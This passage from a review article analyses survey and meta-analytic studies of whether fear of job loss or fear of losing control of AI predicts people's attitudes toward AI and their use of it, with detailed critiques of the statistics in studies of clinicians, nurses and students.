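The overlap also makes it harder to estimate each fear's separate effect. If two fears correlate at 0.713, researchers need about twice as many participants for the same precision as they would if the fears were unrelated. At 0.417, the correlation in Uğur and Dursun's survey, they need only about a fifth more.

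### Fear of the singularity

Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 US adults about the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Their seven statements on fear included concern that AI will surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable, which is closer to fear of lost control than most items on the AI Anxiety Scale are.

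People with more of this fear had less favorable attitudes to AI, with a correlation of −0.30. Part of that correlation comes from the wording of the questions, because one of the four attitude items asked people to place AI between "dangerous" and "safe". The correlation between fear and self-reported use of AI was −0.11 and not statistically significant. This fits the hypothesis that the fear has little effect on use, but with 159 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.05.

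Coelho and colleagues also measured general feelings about the singularity, such as optimism. When they included both fear and feelings in one model, fear had no significant direct link with attitude, and its total effect was positive, meaning that more fearful people appeared to like AI more. This positive effect is probably an artifact of the heavy overlap between the two predictors. In a simple regression based on the published correlations, the effect of fear is close to zero when feelings are held constant. Measuring fear of the singularity may therefore add little to an explanation of attitudes beyond whether people feel good or bad about the idea in general.

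The study did not measure fear of losing a job to AI, so it can't show whether that fear would have had a stronger link with use. Few workplace studies can help. *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety among employees in the age of innovation* (Alsudays, 2026) reviewed 30 studies with 11,638 participants. Its search terms included "existential risk anxiety" and "sociotechnical blindness", but its summary of the studies lists neither as a separately tested variable. Most of the studies used a general anxiety score, and several examined job-replacement anxiety.

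### Why the two fears might affect use differently

There is still a theoretical reason to expect the two fears to have different effects, based on what people can achieve by using or avoiding AI.

*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) draws on a theory that people become afraid when they see a serious threat and doubt they can cope with it, and then try to avoid it. Suppose Elena, a translator, expects AI to take over much of her work. She could learn to edit machine translations quickly to keep her clients, or she could refuse to work with AI and urge other translators to do the same to try to protect the profession. Both responses are reasonable, so the same fear could either increase or reduce her use of AI.

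Neither response would do much about AI escaping human control, which depends on developers and governments.

| Response | Effect on the risk to one's own job | Effect on the risk of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use AI well | May lower it | Almost none |
| Refusing to use AI at work | May lower it if many colleagues join in, or raise it if they don't | Almost none |
| Refusing to give an AI agent access to one's accounts | Little | Protects the accounts, but does little for anyone else |
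| Campaigning for regulation | Depends on the rules | Small for one person, larger for a movement |

Some research supports parts of this argument. *"Remaining Vigilant" While "Enjoying Prosperity"* argues that people under stress invest in resources they will need later, so employees who fear replacement may learn new skills. Jo likewise writes that anxiety about keeping up with AI may spur learning, although too much can lead to avoidance. By contrast, Jo describes existential risk as hard for people to predict, influence or control.

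If the argument is right, job fear could have strong effects on AI use that cancel out. A survey might then find no correlation between the two, because some frightened workers take AI courses while others refuse to open the software. Fear of lost control might also show no correlation with use, but because it gives people little reason to use AI more or less.

The argument assumes that people choose whether to use AI by considering the consequences, and they often don't. Some people boycott a company without expecting to change it, because they don't want to be part of what it does. Others may find AI so unsettling that they avoid even tools they consider harmless. Fear of lost control could lower use in either case. And some people's choices do affect the risk, such as an engineer's decision about whether to work for an AI developer.

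Testing the argument would take data that none of these studies collected:

- **Separate questions about each fear.** Questions about jobs should distinguish the respondent's own job from other people's, since only a threat to one's own job gives a direct personal reason to learn AI. Questions about control should leave out misuse and ordinary errors.
- **Beliefs about what helps.** Job fear should go with more use among people who think AI skills will protect them, and with less use among people who think refusing will protect their profession.
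- **Logs of different kinds of use.** Fear of lost control should affect everyday chatbot use less than it affects how much people let AI agents do for them.
- **Repeated measurements.** *“Remaining Vigilant” While “Enjoying Prosperity”* also predicts that using AI increases job-replacement anxiety, so it matters which came first.

The argument would be hard to defend if fear of lost control predicted lower everyday chatbot use as strongly as fear of job loss did, among people with similar general anxiety who found AI equally useful.

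Using AI could also affect the two fears differently. *It's Scary to Use It, It's Scary to Refuse It* (2025) separates "anticipatory anxiety", about disruptions such as job loss, from "annihilation anxiety", about the erosion of human identity and autonomy. It predicts that people who use AI more will have less anticipatory anxiety but more annihilation anxiety. Its abstract reports that frequent use was linked to dependency on AI but not to anxiety, although it also reports the lowest anxiety among moderate users. Annihilation anxiety covers more than the fear of lost control, so even a clear result would have been only indirect evidence about that fear.

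## Medical professionals: fear of lost control and intention to use AI

In *How do medical professionals make sense (or not) of AI?*, Weber, Wyszynski and colleagues (2024) asked medical workers about both fears and their intention to use AI. People with more of either fear were more willing to use AI. This is surprising because more anxious clinicians were less willing in the studies pooled in *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, although that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no link. The positive link may come largely from how people filled in the questionnaire.

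### What medical workers wrote on Reddit

Before the survey, Weber and colleagues studied what medical workers write about AI unprompted. They collected almost 200 discussions from 2015 to 2022 on four Reddit forums for general medicine, radiology, surgery and psychiatry. Software sorted the discussions into topics based on which words appeared together, and the researchers then read the discussions and labeled passages by hand.

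Job replacement was the most prominent theme. About half of the 1,918 labels concerned AI's effect on medical professions. A medical student asked whether years of studying were worth it, and other users argued about whether radiology would be the easiest field to replace. Some people were eager for AI to take over tedious work, such as reading 100 chest X-rays a day.

Users also worried about errors, and one wrote that a "highly confident entirely wrong answer" can kill somebody. None of the posts that Weber and colleagues quote is about AI escaping human control. This is weak evidence that medical workers don't have this fear, because people on these forums mostly discuss clinical work.

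### The October 2023 survey

Weber and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon MTurk and Prolific, two websites where people complete short tasks for pay. Participants had to work as physicians, nurses or paramedics, or in emergency medical services. Of the 540 people who accepted, 524 came from MTurk. The researchers excluded 16 people with the wrong occupation and 301 who failed an attention check, such as an instruction to give a particular rating. The remaining 223 people had an average age of about 33. They took about 15 minutes and earned $2.11 each. The researchers could not reliably check anyone's profession and did not analyze doctors separately.

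The survey covered four things:

- **Intention to use AI.** Participants rated two statements, one about intending to use AI if they had access to it and one about intending to use it more in the future.
- **Fear.** They completed the AI Anxiety Scale, and the researchers scored its four subscales separately. As before, "sociotechnical blindness" is the subscale on misuse and loss of control.
- **Knowledge.** They rated seven statements comparing themselves with the average person, such as being very familiar with AI.
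- **Use.** They reported how often they used AI in their jobs.

The researchers expected people with more job-replacement anxiety to be less willing to use AI, and people with more knowledge to be more willing. They also expected knowledge to weaken the effect of job-replacement anxiety. They included sociotechnical blindness as an exploratory variable, without a hypothesis.

The correlations went against the expectation about job fear:

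| Fear | Intention to use AI | Self-rated knowledge | Frequency of AI use at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Job replacement | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| AI configuration | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

All four fears correlated positively with intention to use AI, with almost identical correlations for job replacement and sociotechnical blindness. Their correlations with reported use were much weaker. For sociotechnical blindness, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.20, so if the answers are accurate, medical workers who had more of this fear did not use AI much less than others did. Intention correlated with reported use at only 0.19.

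Weber and colleagues conclude that knowledge about AI reduces job-replacement anxiety, and *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* cites them for the finding that AI anxiety stems from low to moderate knowledge. Weber and colleagues drew this idea from their reading of the Reddit posts, but the survey results in the knowledge column contradict it. Self-rated knowledge was unrelated to fear of job replacement and to sociotechnical blindness, and people who rated their knowledge higher were slightly more anxious about learning.

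Weber and colleagues then put knowledge and all four fears into one regression. They had converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1, so each coefficient is the difference in intention between the lowest and highest possible scores. Knowledge had a large coefficient of 0.674. None of the fears had a significant coefficient, although sociotechnical blindness came close to significance at 0.147 (p = 0.052), which is equivalent to intention being about 0.9 points higher on the original seven-point scale.

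The coefficient for job replacement was 0.091 (p = 0.354). It differs from the coefficient for fear of misuse and lost control by only 0.056, and the standard error of that difference is at least 0.12. The survey therefore provides no evidence that either fear matters more than the other, even though the p-value for fear of misuse and lost control is much smaller.

Weber and colleagues suggest that they found no negative effect because they asked about AI in general. They cite a 2023 study by Huo and colleagues, in which people with more AI anxiety were less accepting of AI that assists with diagnosis and treatment, but anxiety was not significantly linked to acceptance of AI that works independently.

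### Does the effect of fear depend on knowledge?

In a second, exploratory regression, Weber and colleagues allowed the effect of each fear to vary with knowledge. This is moderation, and two of the four interactions were statistically significant: job replacement with knowledge (p = 0.035) and sociotechnical blindness with knowledge (p = 0.049). The published coefficients give a slope for each fear, which is the change in intention per unit of that fear when the other fears stay the same:

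Slope for sociotechnical blindness = 0.943 − 1.344 × knowledge

Slope for job replacement = −0.758 + 1.424 × knowledge

The slope for sociotechnical blindness is positive at low knowledge and turns negative at 0.943 / 1.344, or about 0.70. The slope for job replacement starts out negative and turns positive at 0.758 / 1.424, or about 0.53. Here are both slopes for someone in the middle of the knowledge scale and for someone who claims to know a lot:

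| Self-rated knowledge | Average rating from 1 to 7 | Slope for sociotechnical blindness | Slope for job replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.271 | −0.046 |
| 0.8 | 5.8 | −0.132 | 0.381 |

Fear and intention use the same scale, so each slope also gives the change in intention, in points on the original ratings, for each one-point increase in fear. Suppose two nurses rate their knowledge equally and have the same scores on the other fears, but one scores a point higher on sociotechnical blindness. The model predicts that her intention to use AI will be 0.27 points higher than the other nurse's if both rate their knowledge at 0.5, but 0.13 points lower if both rate it at 0.8.

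An extra point of fear of job replacement is associated with almost no difference in intention to use AI at a knowledge score of 0.5, but with 0.38 points more intention at a score of 0.8.

One possible explanation is that well-informed people who worry about lost control might hold back from using AI because they understand what could go wrong, while those who worry about their jobs might use it to keep up. The second part would fit the idea that fear for their jobs gives people a reason to learn AI.

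But the statistical evidence for this pattern is weak. Weber and colleagues tested four interactions and had not predicted the one for sociotechnical blindness. A standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, and neither interaction has a p-value close to that. Adding all four interactions increased the variation in intention explained by the model from 46.1% to only 47.6%. The published figures imply a p-value of about 0.20 for that improvement, so chance could easily have produced it.

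### The survey barely separates the two fears

A more basic problem with comparing the two slopes is that scores for job replacement and sociotechnical blindness correlated at 0.84, higher than in either of the surveys above that measured both fears. If scores follow a bell curve, about 82% of people with above-average fear of job replacement would also score above average on sociotechnical blindness. Only about 40 of the 223 participants would be above average on one fear and below average on the other, some of them only because of measurement error.

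Researchers can estimate how strongly two things would correlate if they could measure both without random error. They divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

The reliabilities here were 0.88 for job replacement and 0.82 for sociotechnical blindness, which gives

0.84 / √(0.88 × 0.82) = 0.84 / 0.85 ≈ 0.99

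After the correction, the two subscales look like nearly the same measure. Sampling error in the 0.84 alone could mean the corrected value is as low as about 0.94, but even then the subscales would differ very little. The corresponding figure in Uğur and Dursun's survey was 0.47, but they asked specifically about a machine revolt.

The same correction raises doubt about the knowledge scale. Knowledge and intention correlated at 0.57, with reliabilities of 0.69 and 0.65, so the corrected correlation is about 0.85. It is this high partly because one statement on the scale is about using AI a lot and another is about being very interested in it, and people who already use AI a lot will usually intend to keep using it. The scale therefore measures something closer to enthusiasm and experience than to knowledge.

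When two fears almost always rise together, a regression can estimate fairly well what happens when both rise, but not what happens when only one does. If it overestimates the effect of one fear, it tends to underestimate that of the other. The two interactions (−1.344 and 1.424) look very much like this kind of error because they are nearly equal and opposite.

Adding the two slopes shows what the model predicts for people whose fears rise together:

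Combined slope = 0.185 + 0.080 × knowledge

This is 0.225 at a knowledge of 0.5 and 0.249 at 0.8, so knowledge makes almost no difference and the reversal disappears. The reversal appears only when comparing people who have more of one fear but not the other, and the survey included very few of them.

Some of the overlap may come from particular statements. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety and its association with willingness to receive AI-related training*, examined how 848 Chinese nurses answered each statement on the scale. Concern about misuse and fear of job replacement were most strongly connected to statements in other subscales. If this is also true of Weber and colleagues' participants, the overlap may have more to do with misuse than with loss of control.

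### Careless answers and agreeing with everything

Of the people with an eligible occupation, 301 (57%) failed attention checks, which is a serious warning about the quality of the data. Weber and colleagues were right to exclude them, but a check catches only some careless people. Someone choosing at random among seven ratings has a one in seven chance of passing a single check. If all 301 were answering at random and there was only one check, another 50 or so random responders would have passed. With two checks, about 6 would have. The researchers do not report how many checks they used.

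At least 207 of the 223 remaining participants must have come from MTurk, because only 16 of the original 540 came from Prolific. The researchers set no requirements for location, language or approval rate, which is the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. Pay depended on having a medical job, so some people may have falsely claimed to have one.

Attention checks don't rule out agreement bias, the tendency to agree with any survey statement, because people who read carefully can have it too. In this survey, agreeing with any of the 21 fear statements raised the anxiety score, and agreeing with either intention statement raised the intention score. People who agreed with everything would therefore look both very frightened of AI and very eager to use it.

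A few participants who agree with almost everything could produce these results. Suppose fear and intention are unrelated among 190 participants and among the other 33, but the 33 agree with almost everything and so score two standard deviations higher on both scales. Across all 223 people, fear and intention would then correlate at about 0.34, as Weber and colleagues found for job replacement.

The same 33 people could also raise the correlation between the two fears, for example from 0.76 to 0.84. In that case the corrected figure of 0.99 is too high, because the correction assumes that errors in the two scores are independent.

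Two features of the results suggest that agreement bias played a role:

- **Learning anxiety had the strongest correlation with intention.** People who feel anxious about reading an AI manual or taking a class should not be especially keen to use AI. In Venkatesh's model, they should be less keen.
- **The correlations were much weaker for reported use.** Saying how often one uses AI does not involve agreeing with a statement about oneself, so agreement bias should affect it less.

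The results for the knowledge scale suggest otherwise. Agreeing with two of its seven statements lowers the score, but agreeing with all seven would still raise it somewhat. In the example with 33 people, fear and knowledge would correlate at about 0.17 if they were otherwise unrelated and knowledge scores were equally spread out. The actual correlations for job replacement and sociotechnical blindness were close to zero. Either agreement bias was weaker than in the example, or knowledgeable people were a little less afraid and the bias hid it.

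The positive correlations may also arise because people who think AI is very capable expect it to be both useful and dangerous. Such mixed feelings are common among doctors. Axios' *Majority of doctors worry about AI driving clinical decisions, survey shows* (2023) reported on another survey in the same month as Weber and colleagues' survey. In it, 65% of doctors were concerned that AI could replace their clinical judgment, and 56% were enthusiastic about AI in a supporting role. If both percentages refer to the same group of doctors, at least 21% were both concerned and enthusiastic.

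Weber and colleagues could not test this explanation because they did not ask how useful participants thought AI was. This omission is important because *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence*, a survey of healthcare workers in Saudi Arabia, found that expecting AI to improve one's work was the strongest predictor of physicians' intention to use it, while perceived risk had no significant link with intention.

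Expecting AI to be powerful would explain why people who fear lost control or job loss also intend to use AI, but it doesn't explain the result for learning anxiety. Agreement bias explains that result better.

The reversed statements offer a simple way to check whether agreement bias explains the correlation of 0.33 between sociotechnical blindness and intention. People who agree both that they are very familiar with AI and that they do not know much about it are probably agreeing out of habit or not reading. If the correlation shrank toward zero after excluding them, agreement bias would be the likely cause. If it stayed about the same, the more interesting explanation would be worth studying properly.

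### Studies of doctors that report the fears separately

Weber and colleagues do not report average scores for the four fears, so it is unclear how frightened their participants were. Two other surveys of doctors do report them. *Artificial Intelligence Challenge in Medicine* (Nabil and Mohammed, 2025) covers 400 Egyptian physicians, and *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* (Başer and colleagues) covers 402 Turkish family physicians. The subscales have different lengths, so the table shows the average score per statement, from 1 to 7.

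| Subscale | Egyptian physicians (median) | Turkish family physicians (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Job replacement | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| AI configuration | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Doctors in both countries scored highest on sociotechnical blindness, whereas job replacement dominated the Reddit discussions. People may write more about their careers than about misuse or loss of control, even if their careers worry them less. The sociotechnical blindness subscale covers misuse and "various problems" as well as loss of control, so a high score does not show that doctors expect AI to escape human control.

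Nabil and Mohammed did not measure intention to use AI or actual use, but they found that both fears were stronger among older physicians, with correlations of 0.29 for job replacement and 0.23 for sociotechnical blindness. Both were weaker among physicians who said they recover easily from stress, with correlations of −0.17 and −0.20. The two fears therefore correlated similarly with age and stress recovery in this sample as well.

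Ongun, Sahin Koze and Altinbas (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety and Patient Safety Attitudes Among Operating Room Professionals*, found a different order among 155 Turkish physicians, nurses and anesthesia technicians, who scored lowest on the sociotechnical blindness subscale and highest on the learning subscale. Participants who believed AI could improve patient safety scored higher on every subscale except sociotechnical blindness. This could support the idea that people who expect more from AI also fear it more. However, the researchers describe high scores as anxiety in one place and as openness to change in another, so it is unclear what the scores mean.

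*Mental health practitioners' perceptions and adoption intentions of AI-enabled technologies* comes closest to a second test of Weber and colleagues' question. It surveyed 392 practitioners in Germany and the United States between July and October 2023. Only 39 were psychiatrists, and most of the others were psychotherapists or psychotherapists in training. Respondents seem to have answered more carefully than Weber and colleagues' did, since only 51 of the 443 people who finished (12%) failed an attention check. The fears were also easier to tell apart, because a model that combined them into one score fit the data less well.

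The researchers asked about AI tools for diagnosis, treatment, feedback on therapy sessions and practice management. They analyzed learning anxiety, job-replacement anxiety and sociotechnical blindness separately, and none was significantly linked with intention to use any of the tools. The standardized coefficients ranged from −0.06 to 0.04 for sociotechnical blindness and from −0.06 to 0.06 for job-replacement anxiety. The margins of error were about ±0.2, so small effects remain possible, but the results do not suggest that either fear strongly discourages practitioners from using AI.

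Sociotechnical blindness was positively linked to intention to *learn* about two of the tools, those for treatment (coefficient 0.15) and practice management (0.14). The researchers suggest that people who worry about AI acting without supervision may want to understand the tools they will have to oversee.

Fear could also increase intention to use AI indirectly by making people want to learn about it, since those who intended to learn about a tool were much more likely to intend to use it. For treatment tools, multiplying the two coefficients (0.153 × 0.577) gives a small indirect effect of about 0.09, which holds only if fear comes before the intention to learn. Agreement bias could also contribute to the link between fear and intention to use, since participants expressed both by agreeing with statements. Most participants were describing plans for tools they had not tried, as 93% had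 never used AI in their clinical practice.

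## Nurses and clinicians: when all AI fears are one score

Weber and colleagues scored four fears separately. Most other studies of clinicians and nurses give each person one anxiety score and usually find that more anxious people like AI less or are less willing to use it. This finding is evidence about fear of uncontrollable AI only if that fear contributed to the score.

### The clinician meta-analysis

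*Predictors of Health Care Practitioners’ Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* pooled 17 studies with 3,871 participants. Four of its results matter most here:

| Predictor | Correlation with intention to use | 95% confidence interval | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.82 | 1,840 |
| Expected performance | 0.66 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 3,295 |
| Anxiety | −0.41 | −0.98 to 0.15 | 391 |
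| Perceived risk | −0.21 | −0.35 to −0.08 | 2,428 |

The anxiety figure comes from only three samples, with about a tenth of the participants. All three showed a negative link, but the interval is so wide that the true average could be anywhere from almost perfectly negative to slightly positive. The paper's tables give the upper limit as −0.15, which would exclude zero, but this must be a misprint because the estimate of −0.41 is midway between −0.98 and 0.15.

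The researchers still call anxiety a barrier to using AI, based on its coefficient of −0.20 (p < 0.001) in a regression that also included trust and the four UTAUT factors. However, the regression was run as if the sample were about 850 people, more than twice the number who had answered questions about anxiety, so the result looks more certain than it is.

"Anxiety" also had a narrow meaning in the paper, whose sample statement is "I feel apprehensive about using the system." A radiologist might agree because she is afraid of missing a tumor, working too slowly or being sued. She is much less likely to be thinking about AI escaping human control, which has little to do with whether she opens a particular diagnostic program. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate types of anxiety.

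Perceived risk has a weaker but better-established link with intention to use AI. Its sample statement describes an ordinary error, in which software malfunctions and marks the wrong area on a scan, so it doesn't measure fear of losing control of AI either.

Intention to use these tools may predict actual use fairly well. The two correlated at 0.75 in three samples with 478 people, before correction for measurement error, compared with 0.19 in Weber and colleagues' survey.

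### From anxiety to attitude to intention

In *Dual mediating effects of anxiety to use and acceptance attitude*, Cho and Seo (2024) tried to explain how anxiety might reduce intention to use AI. They surveyed 180 nursing students at two South Korean universities in January 2023. The students rated, from 1 to 5, their perception of AI (how prepared they felt and how they expected it to affect nursing), their anxiety about using it, their attitude toward accepting it and their intention to use it.

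Anxiety and intention correlated at −0.28. Cho and Seo then estimated the separate paths, holding perception of AI constant:

| Path | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety to attitude | −0.256 | < 0.001 |
| Attitude to intention | 0.246 | < 0.001 |
| Anxiety directly to intention | −0.091 | 0.113 |

Multiplying the first two coefficients gives the indirect effect of anxiety through attitude:

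−0.256 × 0.246 ≈ −0.06

If two students have the same perception of AI but one is a point more anxious, the model predicts that the more anxious student's attitude will be about a quarter of a point worse, which will lower her intention by 0.06 points. Through this path, a student with the highest possible anxiety would have an intention score only about 0.25 points lower than a student with none. The published standard errors give a range of about −0.11 to −0.02 for the indirect effect, so it is small but probably not zero.

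A sample of 180 is too small to show whether anxiety works only through attitude. The direct effect was not significant, but its estimate of −0.091 is larger than the indirect one. The confidence interval for the direct effect runs from −0.204 to 0.022, so it could be zero or about three times the size of the indirect effect.

A bigger problem is that the students answered all the questions at the same time, so the data cannot show whether anxiety or attitude came first. The model assumes that anxiety worsens attitude, but students who already dislike AI might become anxious when they learn they will have to use it. Because the model includes a path between every pair of measures, it would fit the data equally well with the arrow between anxiety and attitude reversed.

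If attitude influences anxiety and not the other way around, anxiety cannot reduce intention by worsening attitude. The indirect effect of −0.06 would then disappear, leaving only the direct effect, which was not significant.

Another factor, such as education about AI, could also influence both anxiety and attitude. The 50 students with some education about AI were less anxious than the others (3.01 compared with 3.38) and had better attitudes (3.93 compared with 3.49). Education may have improved both, or students already comfortable with AI may have been more likely to take courses on it. Researchers could learn more by measuring anxiety at the start of a degree and attitude and intention later, or by randomly assigning some students to an AI course.

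All four anxiety statements were about using AI technology in healthcare, so even with a better design, they would not have measured fear of uncontrollable AI.

### An intention score that included anxiety

Mohamed, Goktas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence acceptance, anxiety, and behavioral intention in the middle east*, gave the full AI Anxiety Scale to 1,055 nursing students in Egypt, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Yemen. Anxiety was the strongest predictor of intention to use generative AI, with a positive coefficient of 0.552. Taken at face value, students who were more anxious about AI were much keener to use it.

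However, the researchers did not ask students about their intentions. They calculated an intention score from the other answers:

intention = 0.2 × (expected performance + expected ease + support available + social influence + anxiety)

An extra point of anxiety therefore raised a student's "intention" score by 0.2 points, even if she had no plans to use AI. The researchers then recalculated the score, giving more weight to measures that varied more between students. Anxiety varied most and got a weight of 0.779, compared with 0.307 for expected performance. The positive link between anxiety and intention comes from this arithmetic, so it isn't evidence of what students intended to do.

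The interpretation is also confused. Mohamed and colleagues predicted that anxiety would weaken the effects of expected performance and ease of use, yet they treat the positive coefficient as support. They recommend reducing students' anxiety to encourage them to use AI, but if the coefficient were real, this would make students less willing to use it.

Students who were more anxious also expected AI to be slightly less useful (−0.151) and slightly harder to use (−0.169). Neither result depends on the intention score. The second fits Venkatesh's account of computer anxiety, but neither separates the four fears.

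### Which fears nurses report most

These studies often combine the fears into one score when predicting attitudes or use, but several also report the four subscales separately. Two surveyed working nurses in China in 2026. *Artificial intelligence literacy, anxiety, and attitudes among registered nurses* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,392 nurses in Chongqing, and *Nurses’ AI training acceptance and tool usage* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) covers 591 at three hospitals in western China. A third, *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students*, covers 526 Chinese students.

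The table shows the average score per statement. For Mohamed and colleagues, it combines the averages they report for men and women.

| Subscale | Mohamed and colleagues (1–7) | Dai and colleagues (1–7) | Guo and colleagues (1–7) | Chinese nursing students (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 3.14 | 3.20 | 3.19 | 2.83 |
| Job replacement | 4.50 | 3.86 | 4.05 | 2.74 |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.19 | 2.70 |
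| AI configuration | 4.06 | 3.60 | 3.39 | 2.61 |

In the three surveys that used seven-point ratings, job replacement and sociotechnical blindness (misuse and loss of control) scored highest and were nearly tied, while learning scored lowest. Dai and colleagues suggest that their nurses' high scores on sociotechnical blindness reflect worry about AI's complex workings and the loss of human warmth in nursing, but the four statements that measure it cover neither.

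The study of Chinese students names learning and job replacement as the main burdens, but its four averages are very close. Its learning subscale was also unreliable, as mentioned earlier, so the evidence for ranking learning first is weak.

That study's main purpose was to sort students into groups with similar patterns of anxiety, using a method called latent profile analysis. This can reveal patterns that an average hides. It found three groups, shown here with average scores per statement from 1 to 5:

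| Subscale | Low anxiety (53%) | Moderate anxiety (13%) | High anxiety (34%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 2.51 | 2.43 | 3.50 |
| Job replacement | 2.22 | 2.14 | 3.79 |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 2.02 | 2.09 | 3.99 |
| AI configuration | 1.71 | 3.97 | 3.96 |

Among the most anxious students, scores were highest for sociotechnical blindness and lowest for learning, the opposite of what the "main burdens" suggest. Learning looks important overall partly because even calm students worry about it a little.

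The moderate group was no more anxious than the low group except on AI configuration. The researchers conclude that these students fear operating and maintaining AI equipment, and recommend teaching them how. But the scale's configuration statements are about humanlike AI, such as humanoid robots, so a course on maintaining hospital equipment would probably do little for students who find such robots unsettling.

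The three groups did not differ significantly in whether they had used AI tools, but the paper's numbers conflict. One table lists 335 students who had used them, while the numbers in the three-group comparison add up to 486. This conflict makes the result less useful as evidence that anxiety does not prevent use.

The names of such groups can also mislead. *Analysis of latent profiles and influencing factors of artificial intelligence anxiety* sorted 715 newly recruited nurses into three groups and called one "High Anxiety-Technology Rejection". Nurses with better attitudes toward AI and more self-efficacy were less likely to be in it. That makes the name understandable, but it isn't evidence that nurses in the group refused to use AI.

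### Whether fear of lost control explains any of these results

Dai and colleagues found that total anxiety correlated at −0.541 with a favorable attitude to AI. This is a strong link, but any of the four fears in the total could be responsible for it. The survey also did not measure intention to use AI or actual use.

Alnazly, Absy and Absy (2026), in *Sociodemographic factors, anxiety and attitudes toward generative artificial intelligence among nurses*, come closer to an answer because they entered the four subscales separately. They surveyed 312 nurses in Amman, Jordan, in December 2024. Each subscale was linked to less positive attitudes when the other three, along with factors such as age and experience with AI, stayed the same:

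| Subscale | Change in positive attitude per point of anxiety | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | −0.077 | 0.022 |
| Job replacement | −0.058 | 0.028 |
| Sociotechnical blindness | −0.064 | 0.031 |
| AI configuration | −0.058 | 0.029 |

So fear of misuse and lost control may have a small link of its own with attitude, but the four coefficients are too similar to rank, and the one for sociotechnical blindness only just reached significance (p = 0.038). If attitude affected intention as strongly as in Cho and Seo's model, which used a different measure of attitude, a one-point increase in this fear would lower intention by only about 0.02 points.

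Guo and colleagues are the most informative about behavior, because they asked nurses whether they had used AI tools at work. About half had. Those who hadn't scored 18.1 points higher on the full scale, which runs from 21 to 147. Breaking that gap down by subscale shows where it came from:

| Subscale | Non-users' score | Users' score | Difference | Share of total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 31.2 | 19.9 | 11.2 | 62% |
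| Job replacement | 25.7 | 22.9 | 2.9 | 16% |
| AI configuration | 11.5 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 14% |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 17.5 | 16.0 | 1.5 | 8% |

Most of the difference in total score came from anxiety about learning. Sociotechnical blindness contributed 8% of the difference, although its four statements make up 19% of the scale, and some of that 8% may reflect fear of misuse. A researcher with only the total score would have missed this and concluded that people who fear AI avoid using it.

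Even the gap in learning anxiety may not mean that anxiety kept nurses from using AI. All 184 nurses at one hospital had used AI tools and none of the 178 at another had, so comparing users with non-users largely means comparing these two hospitals. Nurses at the second may not have had any AI tools to use, and may have been anxious about learning because nobody had shown them how. When Guo and colleagues adjusted for hospital, attitudes, age and work experience, anxiety was not significantly linked to use. But their model combined the four anxiety subscales into one factor, so different fears could still have had opposite effects.

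There was a similar contrast between nurses with and without AI training. The trained nurses scored much lower on learning anxiety (18.4 compared with 27.9) but almost the same on sociotechnical blindness (16.4 compared with 16.9). Most of the trained nurses came from one hospital, so this is weak evidence about the effects of training. Still, it doesn't support the idea that fear of lost control is a misunderstanding that a course on AI would correct.

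Anxiety about learning does not always discourage people, either. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, statements about learning anxiety had the strongest positive links with willingness to receive AI training. Nurses who worry that they don't understand AI may want to learn about it.

None of the links with intention or use in these studies can be attributed to fear of losing control of AI. The meta-analysis and the South Korean study measured nervousness about using a tool, and the Middle Eastern result came from the way the researchers calculated intention. Guo and colleagues' data could allow a better test, because 115 nurses at their remaining hospital had used AI tools and 114 had not. Comparing the two groups' responses to the statements about AI getting out of control and robots becoming autonomous would show whether users and non-users with the same employer differ in this fear.

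## Students and teachers: fear of AI and its use in education

Students have reasons to be wary of using AI that nurses do not. A teacher may treat AI use as cheating, and a student who lets a chatbot write every essay may never learn to write one. Education surveys often classify these worries as AI anxiety, and students with more of it tend to be slightly less willing to use AI. These surveys provide little evidence about fear of losing control of AI, because their questions rarely cover it.

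### A survey of language learners

In *Psychological determinants of GenAI adoption for foreign language education*, Wang and Liu (2026) added AI anxiety to UTAUT2, a later version of UTAUT that also covers enjoyment, value for money and habit. They analyzed answers from 632 people recruited online and in person. Two-thirds were women, about half were in their twenties, and 57% were undergraduates.

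The hypotheses were about students using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. But the survey ran from October 26, 2024 to January 29, 2025, and Wang and Liu date the model's launch to January 20, so most participants were probably thinking of an earlier version or of AI tools in general.

The table shows how each factor was linked to intention to use AI. The coefficients are standardized and hold the other factors constant.

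| Factor | Coefficient | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Social influence | 0.295 | 0.484 |
| Habit | −0.293 | −0.498 |
| Value for money | 0.235 | 0.453 |
| Expected performance | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Expected ease of use | 0.096 | 0.186 |
| AI anxiety | −0.085 | −0.202 |
| Enjoyment | 0.037 (not significant) | 0.033 |

Together, these factors explained 45.4% of the variation in intention. Intention, habit and available support explained 37.9% of the variation in reported use.

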